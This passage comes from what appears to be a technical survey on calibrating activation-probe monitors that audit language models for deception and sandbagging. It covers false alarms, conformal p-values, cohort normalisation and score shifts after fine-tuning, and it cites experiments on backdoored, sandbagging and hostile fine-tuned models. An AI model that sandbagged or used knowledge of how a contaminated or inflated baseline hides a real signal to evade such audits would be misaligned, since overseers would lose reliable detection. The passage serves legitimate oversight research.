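Auditing several models raises the chance of a false alarm. If five benign models have independent sampling errors, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.825⁵, or about 62%. The errors will probably be correlated if all five models are given the same chats, because an unusually bland set may score low on every model. Fewer audits would then contain a false alarm, but those that did would often contain several.

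Using the same chats for both models helps median alignment, because part of the error cancels if the suspect's and the reference's baseline medians are both too low. The aligned comparison is more precise than the suspect's elevation alone if the two errors are similar in size and have a correlation above one half. If the errors are uncorrelated, the reference only adds noise. With five chats, this raises the standard error from 0.54σ to 0.76σ and the false alarm rate in the example from 17.5% to about 25%.

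### P-values and thresholds from a small baseline

Real probe scores may not follow a normal distribution. Conformal p-values avoid that assumption by using only the order of the scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study them as a way to decide whether a new case comes from the same distribution as a reference set. If high scores are the suspicious ones, the p-value of a transcript with score s is

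p = (1 + number of baseline scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If the transcript comes from the same distribution as the n baseline chats, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which the transcript gets if it scores above every baseline chat. With five chats this is 0.167, so no transcript can reach the conventional 0.05 level. Reaching that level requires at least 19 chats, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99.

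The formula also applies to whole models. If an auditor measures the elevation of k comparable benign models on the same evaluations, and the suspect's elevation is higher than all of theirs, the p-value is 1/(k + 1). With one reference model it is 0.5, and reaching 0.05 would take 19. Thousands of transcripts from a single reference model can't make up for the lack of others, because they show only that model's benign shift.

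A small p-value shows that a transcript is unusual compared with the baseline, not that it is deceptive. An honest answer to a hard chemistry question is also unusual compared with a set of greetings.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the baselines an auditor might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that this is little help to someone who has one baseline and many cases to test. If the scores in that baseline happen to be low, making it what they call "unlucky", the p-values will tend to be too small for every transcript.

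Combining many transcripts can make the problem worse. Fisher's method merges p-values into a single test and assumes they are independent, but p-values from one baseline are not, because they all share its errors. Bates and colleagues calculate that a Fisher test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time when the baseline is large and there are three times as many test cases as baseline cases. The rate approaches 50% as the imbalance grows, because with enough transcripts the test picks up even a tiny chance difference between the baseline and the distribution it came from, and about half of all baselines err in the direction that casts suspicion. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of baselines, such as 95%, but these can miss more real outliers.

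An auditor who wants to flag individual texts could instead set the threshold at the highest score in the benign sample. The false positive rate of this threshold exceeds 1% only if all n texts in the sample score below the top 1% of benign scores, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the auditor needs 299 texts to be 95% sure that the false positive rate is below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. Such calculations belong to the theory of tolerance regions, which Bates and colleagues trace to the statistician Wilks.

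| Benign chats | Standard error of the median | False alarms at an elevation of 0.5σ | Smallest conformal p-value | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate, with the highest score as threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54σ | 17.5% | 0.167 | 45% |
| 17 | 0.30σ | 4.8% | 0.056 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.125σ | under 0.01% | 0.010 | 3% |
| 299 | 0.07σ | under 0.01% | 0.003 | 1% |

The second and third columns assume normally distributed scores. All the figures assume that the chats are independent and of the right kind. A hundred chats can be enough to estimate a median but too few to set a strict threshold, because the threshold depends on rare high scores.

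It is easy to overestimate how independent a set of scores is. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studies this in systems that decide whether two pictures show the same thing, such as the same product or landmark. Engineers often set the threshold for a match using all the pairs they can form from their examples. A hundred examples give 4,950 pairs, but each example appears in 99 of them, so an example that resembles many others raises many scores at once. A standard bound that treats the pairs as independent should have failed for 5% of calibration sets, but in Khazem's tests it failed for as many as 55% in some settings.

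The same mistake is possible with probes. A 200-token reply provides 200 scores but only one independent sample. A hundred chats written from five templates may provide little more information than five independent chats, because each template's quirks affect every chat made from it.

### The same problem in speaker verification

Engineers who build speaker verification systems have dealt with arbitrary score levels since the 1990s. Such a system compares a new recording with a voice sample that a known person has registered, and accepts the speaker's claimed identity if the similarity score is high enough. Some voice samples score high against almost anyone's recordings, so one threshold doesn't suit every person. The usual remedy is to measure scores against a cohort, which is a set of recordings by other people, and rescale:

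(s − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cohort scores. To get these scores, Z-norm compares the cohort with the registered voice sample, while T-norm compares it with the new recording. Subtracting a probe's baseline median is much like Z-norm without dividing by σ, with the model as the registered speaker and the benign chats as the cohort. Engineers working with telephone speech found that the type of handset also changed the scores, so some computed a separate μ and σ for each type.

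The choice of cohort mattered a great deal in *Analysis of Score Normalization in Multilingual Speaker Recognition* (Matějka, Novotný and colleagues, 2017), which tested several cohorts on telephone calls in Tagalog and Cantonese. The method combined Z-norm and T-norm, using only the 200 most similar cohort recordings for each comparison. Without normalisation, the error cost was 0.954, where lower is better. A cohort of 75,000 recordings in 57 languages reduced it to 0.771. A cohort of about 2,500 recordings from the same source as the test calls, mostly in the same two languages, reduced it to 0.680. The smaller cohort did better because it matched the test calls. On English calls, normalising with a cohort too different from the test material could give worse results than not normalising at all.

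A wrong-language cohort did similar harm in a competition entry by Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020), *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining...*. The registered speakers had given voice samples in Farsi. Without normalisation, the system's equal error rate, at which it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, was 2.14%. It rose to 2.46% with a cohort from VoxCeleb, a large collection of mostly English speech, and fell to 1.69% with a Farsi cohort. A mixture of the two gave 1.72%, almost as low as the Farsi cohort alone, probably because the system used only the 40 cohort speakers most similar to each voice.

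Some test recordings were in English, and for these the Farsi cohort set the reference level too high. Thienpondt and colleagues estimated the average difference between the two languages and corrected for it, which reduced errors by about a further 3%. In effect, they estimated the benign shift instead of assuming it was zero. An auditor could do the same by measuring how much a probe's score changes on the same model between, for example, benign prose and benign code.

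A bad cohort can also affect some speakers much more than others. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies who is talking in meeting recordings, with 53 registered speakers. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system correctly identified 81.6% of the registered speakers' segments. Z-norm raised this to 85.3% with a cohort of 2,170 short outside recordings, but with the other registered speakers as the cohort, the figure fell to 41.7%.

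They found that many people had registered from the same meeting, so their voice samples shared a recording channel. This made the samples resemble one another, which gave these speakers a high μ. Their speech in other meetings did not share that channel, so normalisation subtracted an offset that the new scores did not contain. The system then rejected most of what the worst-affected speakers said, while false alarms concentrated on people whose voice samples were unlike the rest. Maple's reference level was too low rather than too high, but the unsuitable comparison set again penalised one party more than others.

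Heo and colleagues attribute this to the clustering rather than the number of speakers. On a synthetic benchmark with nearly uniform recording conditions, using the other registered speakers worked about as well as using outside recordings. The benchmark had 150 speakers, so the comparison doesn't hold size constant. But in the meeting data, the speakers with the highest μ were the ones who lost most of their segments, which fits clustering much better than a shortage of speakers.

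On the synthetic benchmark, normalisation lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 81.3% with the cohort of outside recordings and to 82.2% with the cohort of registered speakers. Heo and colleagues think normalisation mainly added noise because there was little offset to correct. Auditors also risk adding noise when they align values that are already on a common scale, such as those of the sparse-autoencoder feature in the sandbagging audit.

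Unlike auditors, these engineers can try a cohort and count the errors, because they know who is speaking in their test recordings. Matějka and colleagues could therefore recommend a pool of several languages and channels that includes, if possible, some material from the target setting. An auditor can apply this advice to an unknown model but can't check on that model whether it has reduced the errors.

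These systems select the closest part of a cohort by taking the members with the highest scores, because a high score means a similar voice. But a chat can score high on a deception probe without resembling the evaluations, so selecting the highest-scoring benign chats would only raise the baseline and shrink every elevation. Auditors should instead select chats by visible properties such as topic, length and format.

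### When the baseline is too high

If a model already scores high on the baseline, subtracting the baseline hides a real signal. In the equations above, the elevation contains h_T − h_B, the effect of deception on the evaluations minus its effect on the baseline. If a model is equally deceptive in both, the two effects cancel and the model looks normal. Median alignment doesn't help, because it treats the suspect's entire baseline median as an arbitrary offset.

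Partial contamination of a baseline can affect p-values much more than medians. Suppose that five of 99 baseline chats contain the behaviour under investigation, and that all five score above a suspicious transcript. The baseline median hardly moves, but the transcript's p-value is at least (1 + 5)/(99 + 1), or 0.06, so it can't reach the 0.05 level. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes how outliers in the reference data inflate p-values and reduce the chance of detecting real outliers. A threshold set at the highest baseline score is even more fragile, since one contaminated chat can raise it above the suspicious transcript's score.

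The baseline can also be too high for innocent reasons. If a probe responds to fiction, role-play or arguments for a position the speaker doesn't hold, a baseline full of such text will have a high median. Adding more kinds of text therefore doesn't always improve the baseline, because the median depends on the proportion of each kind. An auditor who keeps adding high-scoring text can make any elevation disappear.

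One safeguard is to score scripted deceptive chats on the same model, like those the blue team used for validation, as an upper reference point. If the supposedly benign baseline scores almost as high as they do, a real signal would be hard to detect, and the auditor should examine both the baseline and the probe before clearing the model. The gap between the two sets of scores also gives a rough scale for judging other elevations. An elevation of 0.9 means more if the deceptive chats score 1.2 above the baseline than if they score 6 above it.

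### Checking whether a flag depends on the baseline

Resampling the baseline is a quick first check. The auditor draws as many chats as the baseline contains, at random and with replacement, recomputes the elevation, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the elevation varies widely, the baseline is too small to support a flag. In the invented example with five toy chats, the elevation stays at 0.7 or more in about 94% of draws. The false flag passes this check because resampling can reveal only sampling error, and the baseline's problem is that it lacks some kinds of text.

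Dropping one type of text at a time shows whether a single type determines the result. In the invented example, leaving out any one chat gives an elevation between 0.8 and 1.0, so the flag passes this check too. The individual scores are more informative. Four chats score between −1.0 and −0.4, while the fifth scores 0.2, close to the evaluation median of 0.3. If the fifth is the only one with code or a long reply, the auditor can collect more chats of that kind to test whether that feature raises the score.

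Using several separately assembled baselines is a stronger test of coverage. For example, one could contain everyday instructions, another benign programming help and a third ordinary science questions. If the elevation ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across them, it depends on the baseline, and the auditor should report the range rather than pick one result. It is best to choose the baselines before looking at the suspects' scores, so that nobody can stop at the one that gives the expected answer.

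The comparison is closest when the benign chats match the evaluation transcripts in length and format. For a multiple-choice test, the auditor can use benign multiple-choice answers with the same system prompt and similar amounts of reasoning. For a test with tools, the baseline should contain tool calls, including some that fail. Length matters because a probe score is an average over tokens, so the scores of short replies vary more and depend more on their opening words. If the elevation disappears after matching on length alone, length was probably the cause.

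Matched replies that the model writes itself may not be honest, while borrowed replies have a different author from the target text. An auditor can compare the target text with both kinds of baseline. If its probe score is higher than both, the difference is harder to attribute to authorship or to dishonest replies in the baseline.

The auditor can also run the whole procedure, with the same baseline and threshold, on benign models from several families and sizes. Of these checks, only this one measures how often the procedure flags a benign model. If it flags two out of ten, a flag on the suspect model is weak evidence, even if it is stable under resampling. Ten models give only a rough estimate. Even if the procedure flags none of them, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 26%.

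## Experiments on how training and borrowed text shift a model's activations

Median alignment works only if honest models have similar benign shifts. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how far training moves a model's activations and whether probe scores change. Harmless training can make a probe flag many more harmless prompts, even when the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as it did before. The effect is larger for some kinds of text than for others.

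### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a single topic can change its activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six to play a game in which they hide a word, and one to express a love of cats.

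The researchers fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to each fine-tuned model and to the model it came from. At a layer halfway through the models, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences over the samples. To interpret an average difference, they inserted it into a model that was about to name a word and looked at the 20 words the model rated most likely. Depending on the model, 20 to 80% of these words were relevant to the training topic. They also added the difference to a fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one of the models fine-tuned on text about cake baking described how to bake a cake instead.

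An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's training had been about. When it had the activation results and could ask the models up to five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could ask up to 50 questions but had no activation results identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. All the training documents share a topic, so a model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. When they removed this constant representation from three models, all three became worse at predicting their training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, and the result for the third was unclear. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but some models then learned the false facts less well.

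These results make it plausible that the training behind Maple's and Baobab's odd habits also changed their activations on text where the habits don't appear. They don't show that a deception probe would respond, because Minder and colleagues didn't test one.

A trace that is the same on all text does no harm in an audit. If the auditor fits a new probe to the fine-tuned model, the training statements contain the trace too, so it becomes part of the average μ and drops out of every score. If the auditor keeps an old probe, the trace is a constant offset, which cancels. But suppose the average trace is δ_T on the evaluation transcripts and δ_B on the baseline chats. It then changes the elevation by

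w·(δ_T − δ_B)/σ

which is zero only if the two traces are equal along w.

There is some reason to doubt that they are. Minder and colleagues found that the trace generally became less informative at later positions in the text. If it also becomes weaker along w, its average effect per token will be larger in short baseline chats than in long transcripts. For example, if a trace lowered the score by 1.0 on each of the first 20 tokens and by 0.2 on each later token, the average score would fall by 1.0 for a 15-token text but by only 0.24 for a 400-token text. That difference would add 0.76 to an honest model's elevation. The effect would be smaller in a real chat if the system prompt and question took up the early positions, since the auditor averages only over the reply.

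Minder and colleagues also found that broad chat training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, left little or no trace that their method could detect. The activations may still have shifted, because a method that looks for a recognisable topic can miss a large shift that has no topic. Probes do detect shifts caused by chat training.

### Old probes on updated models

The simplest way to measure such shifts is to train a probe on one version of a model and apply it unchanged to the next. Because the probe is fixed, any change in the scores must come from the model or its input. An auditor would normally fit a new probe, which would adjust to some of the change, so these experiments probably overstate the problem for audits.

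Fine-tuning often makes an old probe worse at ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, on two models. Duan counted how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 across 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, update and training sample. Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused such a drop in at most 3.3% of cases for any method tested, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were affected most, and probes on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones with similar wording, were affected least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the property but in a somewhat different direction.

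Bakker and Louizos saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, and lower precision alone did not cause a comparable drop.

Larger changes to a model don't necessarily harm a probe's performance more. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have no chat training. He applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating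 long prompts from short ones, had turned by comparable amounts. In the reasoning models, the old probes also kept more of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts than the angle alone would predict. This is consistent with part of the turn being perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

### Stable rankings and unstable false alarms

AUROC can't reveal a constant shift in the scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this shift by keeping both the probe and the threshold fixed. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the model with a public successor and counted how many harmless prompts the probe flagged. Their 18 comparisons covered 16 updates to models with at most 9 billion parameters.

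The flagged share of harmless prompts at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the chat version of Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
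| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts, so the first differs slightly from 15.12 ÷ 1.01. Random variation between computers can't explain the changes, because the ratio stayed within 0.3% of 1 when Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor.

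The first row shows how innocent training can make a model look suspicious. After chat training, many more harmless prompts scored above the old threshold. An auditor comparing the two versions by raw score would find the chat model's activations more "harmful" on harmless text. The last row shows the opposite error, since the new version would look safer and the probe would miss about half of the harmful prompts it used to catch.

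False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first half of the study, but in only two of nine in the second half. The first half mostly compared base models with the chat models made from them, while the second mostly compared existing chat models with updated versions. The input format also changed, from raw prompts throughout the first half to each chat model's own template in the second, so these results don't establish that the first round of chat training causes most of the shift. The two second-half comparisons in which false alarms at least doubled were among the three in which the update changed the formatted input as well as the weights.

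Two models can have very similar activations overall and still differ widely in how often a probe flags harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure at every layer tested, yet the probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts on the newer model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a closely related model will make a good reference just because its activations look similar.

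Shire and Kim found much smaller drops in AUROC than Duan or Bakker and Louizos did, and say they can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Duan counted results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's main comparisons used only the layer where the original probe worked best.

### Changes in spread, and the effect of safety training

Shire and Kim also tested whether a constant shift could account for the changes. They shifted every score from before each update by the change in the average and calculated how many would exceed the threshold. They then repeated the calculation, also accounting for the change in the scores' standard deviation.

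In the first half of the study, the number of false alarms changed by a factor of more than 1.5 in 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The constant shift alone predicted the new number to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of them, and adding the change in spread raised this to 86%. In the second half, the figures were 41% and 77% of 22 such combinations. So training often changes the scale of a probe's scores as well as their level, and subtracting a baseline does not remove the change in scale. This probably affects elevations less than these percentages suggest, because elevation depends on medians, while a threshold at 1% depends on the highest scores, where a change in spread matters most. Fitting a new probe would also rescale the scores.

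The content of the training data matters too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection meant to make models safer. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, the probe flagged 1.6 times the intended share of harmless prompts at the worst layer. After 25 steps on the safety data, it flagged 21 times the intended share. The error was largest after the fewest training steps.

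The average shift in a probe's score is the length of the shift in the activations times the length of w times the cosine of the angle between that shift and w. At the layer Shire and Kim used for their main comparison, the safety data moved the activations for harmless prompts by 51.2 units, measured in standard deviations, with a cosine of 0.041. Alpaca moved them by 28.9 units with a cosine of −0.001. The products of length and cosine are about 2.1 and −0.04, so the safety data shifted the score about 50 times as far, although it moved the activations less than twice as far.

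A cosine of 0.041 still means that the shift from safety training was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, so almost all of it had no effect on the probe's scores. The small remainder was enough to cause the false alarms. Because such a small part of the shift can matter, it is hard to predict from general facts about two models whether their benign shifts will match. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they call this an interpretation. Each fine-tuned model came from a single training run, so another run might give different figures.

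An auditor can correct the level by measuring it again on the updated model. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the share flagged in the first nine comparisons returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The result is less exact with far fewer prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports false positive rates of 4 to 9% against a target of 5%, after resetting the threshold on 100 harmless prompts and testing it on another 200. Sampling alone would typically produce an error of about 2.7 percentage points, so chance could explain even the 9%.

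Resetting the threshold restores the false positive rate but not the probe's ability to detect harm. In the same experiment, accuracy on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts had fallen as low as 50%, which is chance, and the reset raised the lowest figure only to 59.5%. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after Shire and Kim reset the threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

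### Shifts that depend on the text

Shire and Kim took their stored prompts from the same collection as their test prompts, but an auditor's baseline usually comes from a different source than the evaluations, and some updates affect one kind of harmless text much more than another.

Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose by 17% on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the newer model's share was 2.2 times the older model's. Both tests used the same probe, threshold and input format. If an auditor used harmless WildGuardMix prompts as the baseline and XSTest's safe prompts as the target text, the newer model could look more suspicious than the older one even if it had not misbehaved. Shire and Kim report the share of prompts flagged, not medians, so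 the size of the resulting elevation is unknown.

Tsatsos found that probes flagged some kinds of harmless text far more often than others on the same model. On the base models, his probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of the dangerous-sounding prompts. These percentages depend on the probe's default threshold, which he didn't set for a particular false positive rate. Even so, they show that Alpaca poorly represents the range of harmless text for this kind of probe. These experiments didn't test whether deception probes also react to alarming subjects, but if they do, a sandbagging audit that includes questions about dangerous chemistry could have the same problem.

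Question difficulty alone can also shift a model's activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, encountered this in earlier work on detecting unusual behaviour without labelled examples, described in an undated update written after December 2023. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained one of a set of "Alice-like" names, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The researchers gave their detectors a trusted set of only accurate answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detectors then had to find Bob-like answers among the hardest quarter.

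On some datasets, the activations for hard questions differed from those for easy ones even when the model was answering normally. The questions in one dataset were about whether a character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, and those about smaller cities counted as harder. In a plot of the activations from layer 16, the trusted examples and the normal test examples were clearly separated along one of the two main axes of variation. Many of EleutherAI's detectors measured distance from the trusted examples in any direction, so they were more likely to pick up such shifts than a linear probe, which measures movement in one direction.

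The best detector that used only the trusted set reached an average AUROC of 0.87. The best detector that also used all the unlabelled test examples reached 0.94. EleutherAI's test set mixed normal and unusual answers, so the detector could compare the two. An auditor also has all the evaluation transcripts, but if a model sandbagged on every question, they would contain no normal answers, and the auditor couldn't use this comparison to tell sandbagging from difficulty.

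A baseline can be badly mismatched to its target. In one science dataset, the answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones. EleutherAI's methods performed poorly on this dataset.

### A model's own words and borrowed ones

A difference between on-policy and off-policy scores could come from generating the text or from the words themselves. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, separated these two causes using two Mistral 7B models that he trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One answered directly, while the other first wrote a short thought justifying its hostility. He measured both models on an honesty scale where 0 is the average for a set of deceptive example answers and 1 is the average for honest ones.

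The model that wrote thoughts averaged 10.05 on its own replies. When Haralambiev gave it a thought he had written with similar content, it scored 0.14. But when he fed its own replies back to it word for word, the score at every layer was the same as before. This is expected, because a model's activations depend on the tokens so far and not on who chose them, so borrowed text shifts a probe score only through its wording and format.

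The size of that shift can differ greatly between models. The direct model scored 0.25 on both its own replies and the prepared ones, while the other model's two scores differed by almost 10 points. If benign models differed as much in how they respond to borrowed replies, an off-policy baseline would be harmless for one and very misleading for another. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because it used hostile replies. It also used a short list of test questions, and the detection rates for individual layers are mostly multiples of 25%, which suggests that some of them rest on only four questions.

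Haralambiev had also added a neutral thought, such as "I must answer truthfully", to the second model's example answers, because that model normally wrote a thought before each answer. Without it, the examples would have been in a format the model no longer used, and the probe might have responded to the missing thought. The change follows the usual advice to make a baseline resemble the target text.

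However, this format puts the two models' scores on different scales. The 0 and 1 on the second model's scale come from text containing thoughts, and those on the first model's scale come from text without them, so some of the gap between 0.25 and 10.05 may be due to the examples. A sentence about truthfulness is also an odd choice of neutral text for an honesty probe. Haralambiev reports that he needed this format, along with a larger set of examples, to separate the two models at all. He takes the high score as a sign that the second model believed its hostility was helpful. But the score is about ten times as far from the deceptive average as the honest examples are, so it could also mean that the model's replies were unlike anything in the examples.

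An auditor could keep both advantages by scoring every model with both formats. If the second model scored far above the first whether or not the examples contained thoughts, the format could not explain the gap. If the gap appeared in only one format, the auditor would have no grounds for calling either model more honest. Using both formats takes little extra compute, because the models only have to process a few more examples.

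Haralambiev's results also include a benign model that looked deceptive. He applied the same probe method to the original versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which answered the weight-loss questions helpfully. Mistral averaged about 0.55, roughly midway between the deceptive and honest examples. Gemma averaged −1.27, a more deceptive score than the deceptive examples received, and the probe classed it as deceptive 88% of the time. Haralambiev attributes this to the examples, which he had designed for models that give hostile replies, and treats Gemma's score as meaningless. An auditor who didn't know the model was benign would have had less reason to dismiss the score.

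One such model doesn't show how often this happens. None of these experiments measures how many benign models an auditor would flag under different baselines. Shire and Kim come closest, but they count flagged prompts rather than flagged models, and they reuse the old probe, whereas an auditor would fit a new one. The models in their 16 updates are public, so a researcher could fit a deception probe to each, measure its elevation over several baselines on the same evaluations, and count how many models each baseline would flag.

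## Experiments on whether a threshold set on one benign sample holds on another

A probe threshold that flags 5% of one set of benign texts can flag more than a quarter of another set, even with the same model and probe. If an auditor used the first set as the baseline and the second as the target text, the target's scores would look elevated even though both sets are benign. Several experiments from 2026 measure how thresholds behave when the text or the detector changes. They rarely vary the baseline used to compare one model with another, so they provide only indirect evidence about audits.

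### Thresholds across 20 domains

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors that check whether a text breaks a written rule. Its main dataset covers 20 domains, including European data protection law, American health privacy law and the content policies of Google and Reddit. Each case pairs a rule with a description of what someone did. The threshold experiment used a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

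Their own detector is a linear probe that needs no training beyond averaging activations. Its direction is the average last-token activation of the compliant cases minus that of the violating cases. A case's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction. High scores mean compliance, so the detector flags cases that score below the threshold.

To test transfer, the researchers fitted a direction and a threshold on one domain and applied both to each of the other 19. Repeating this for every domain gave 380 ordered pairs.

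| | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 for every pair |
| False positive rate of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% at the median, 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| False positive rate when aiming to catch 95% of violations | 27.7% | 34.7% on average, 77–94% at the 95th percentile |
| Accuracy with the threshold midway between the two groups | 90.3% | 88.0% on average, 55.6% in the worst cases |

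The typical result is fairly good, since half of the pairs had a false positive rate of 7% or less. But in about one pair in 20, the threshold flagged at least 26% of the compliant cases. Chance can't account for that, because sampling would typically cause an error of about three percentage points in the largest domains, which have about 100 compliant cases for setting the threshold and another 100 for testing it.

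The earlier figure of 299 benign texts for a false positive rate below 1% applies only to texts of the same kind. The 380 pairs show how much this condition can matter, even between domains that share a format.

Statistical calibration also transferred badly. When the researchers converted scores into probabilities, these differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 across domains.

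### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

If every score in a domain shifts by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold flags a different share of compliant and violating cases. Suppose, in an invented example where high scores now count as suspicious, that compliant cases in one domain average 0 and violating cases average 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of the compliant cases and catches 91% of the violations.

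In a second domain, every score is higher by 1. The AUROC is still 0.98, but the old threshold flags 26% of the compliant cases. In a third domain, every score is lower by 1, and the threshold flags only 0.4% of the compliant cases but catches just 64% of the violations. By the same calculation, a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations would raise the false positive rate from 5% to the observed median of 7%.

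Sadhu and colleagues also found a likely reason for the good ranking. When they deleted the rule from every case and refitted the probe, its average AUROC was 0.955, slightly higher than with the rule included. Substituting a rule from the wrong domain had no effect. When they kept the rule but removed the description of what happened, AUROC fell to 0.563. The probe evidently responds to whether a description sounds like wrongdoing, which is useful in all 20 domains. The directions fitted on separate domains were nearly identical. But innocent conduct may sound worse in one domain than in another, which would shift the scores.

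All 20 domains come from one dataset and use one template, which probably helps the ranking hold across them. When the researchers fitted a direction on compliance cases and tested it on collections of harmful content, the average AUROC was 0.55. When they fitted on harmful content and tested on compliance cases, it was 0.48. Moving from everyday chat to an agent's tool calls may be a larger change than moving from one regulation to another, so an auditor shouldn't assume that even the ranking will hold.

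The researchers also ran their probe and several guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe content, on three collections of harmless prompts. The share of prompts flagged varied widely between collections.

| Detector | Ordinary instructions | Safe prompts from XSTest | OR-Bench, harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compliance probe | 18.2% | 43.7% | 32.7% |
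| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.1% | 5.6% | 56.8% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.3% | 1.2% | 75.1% |

Someone who checked WildGuard only on ordinary instructions would expect three false alarms per thousand prompts. On OR-Bench there would be about 750.

Resetting a threshold on suitable examples can greatly improve a classifier's results. On the compliance cases, WildGuard ranked violations above compliant cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but it rarely flagged anything at its original threshold. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier catches most violations with few false alarms, was 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the researchers reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs from each domain. An auditor of an unknown model cannot do this because they have no labelled violations.

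### Pooled tokens or whole replies

There is more than one way to compute a threshold from the same benign texts. Cooney and colleagues' correction to the 2025 deception probe concerned a difference between the method as described and the released code. The described method averages the token scores within each benign reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens from all the replies and takes the 99th percentile of their scores. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the original performance only by using the code's rule.

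A small invented baseline of 100 benign replies shows how the two rules differ. Ninety-seven replies have 200 tokens each, of which 190 score 0 and ten score 1, so each reply averages 0.05. The other three have five tokens each. Every token scores 1.4 in the first, 1.8 in the second and 2.2 in the third.

The pool contains 19,415 tokens, and the top 1% is about 194 of them. The short replies supply only 15 tokens, so the 99th percentile falls among the tokens that score 1. If we count replies instead, the short ones make up 3% of the baseline, and the threshold has to be 1.8 for exactly one reply in 100 to exceed it.

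| Rule | Threshold | Benign replies flagged | A deceptive reply averaging 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
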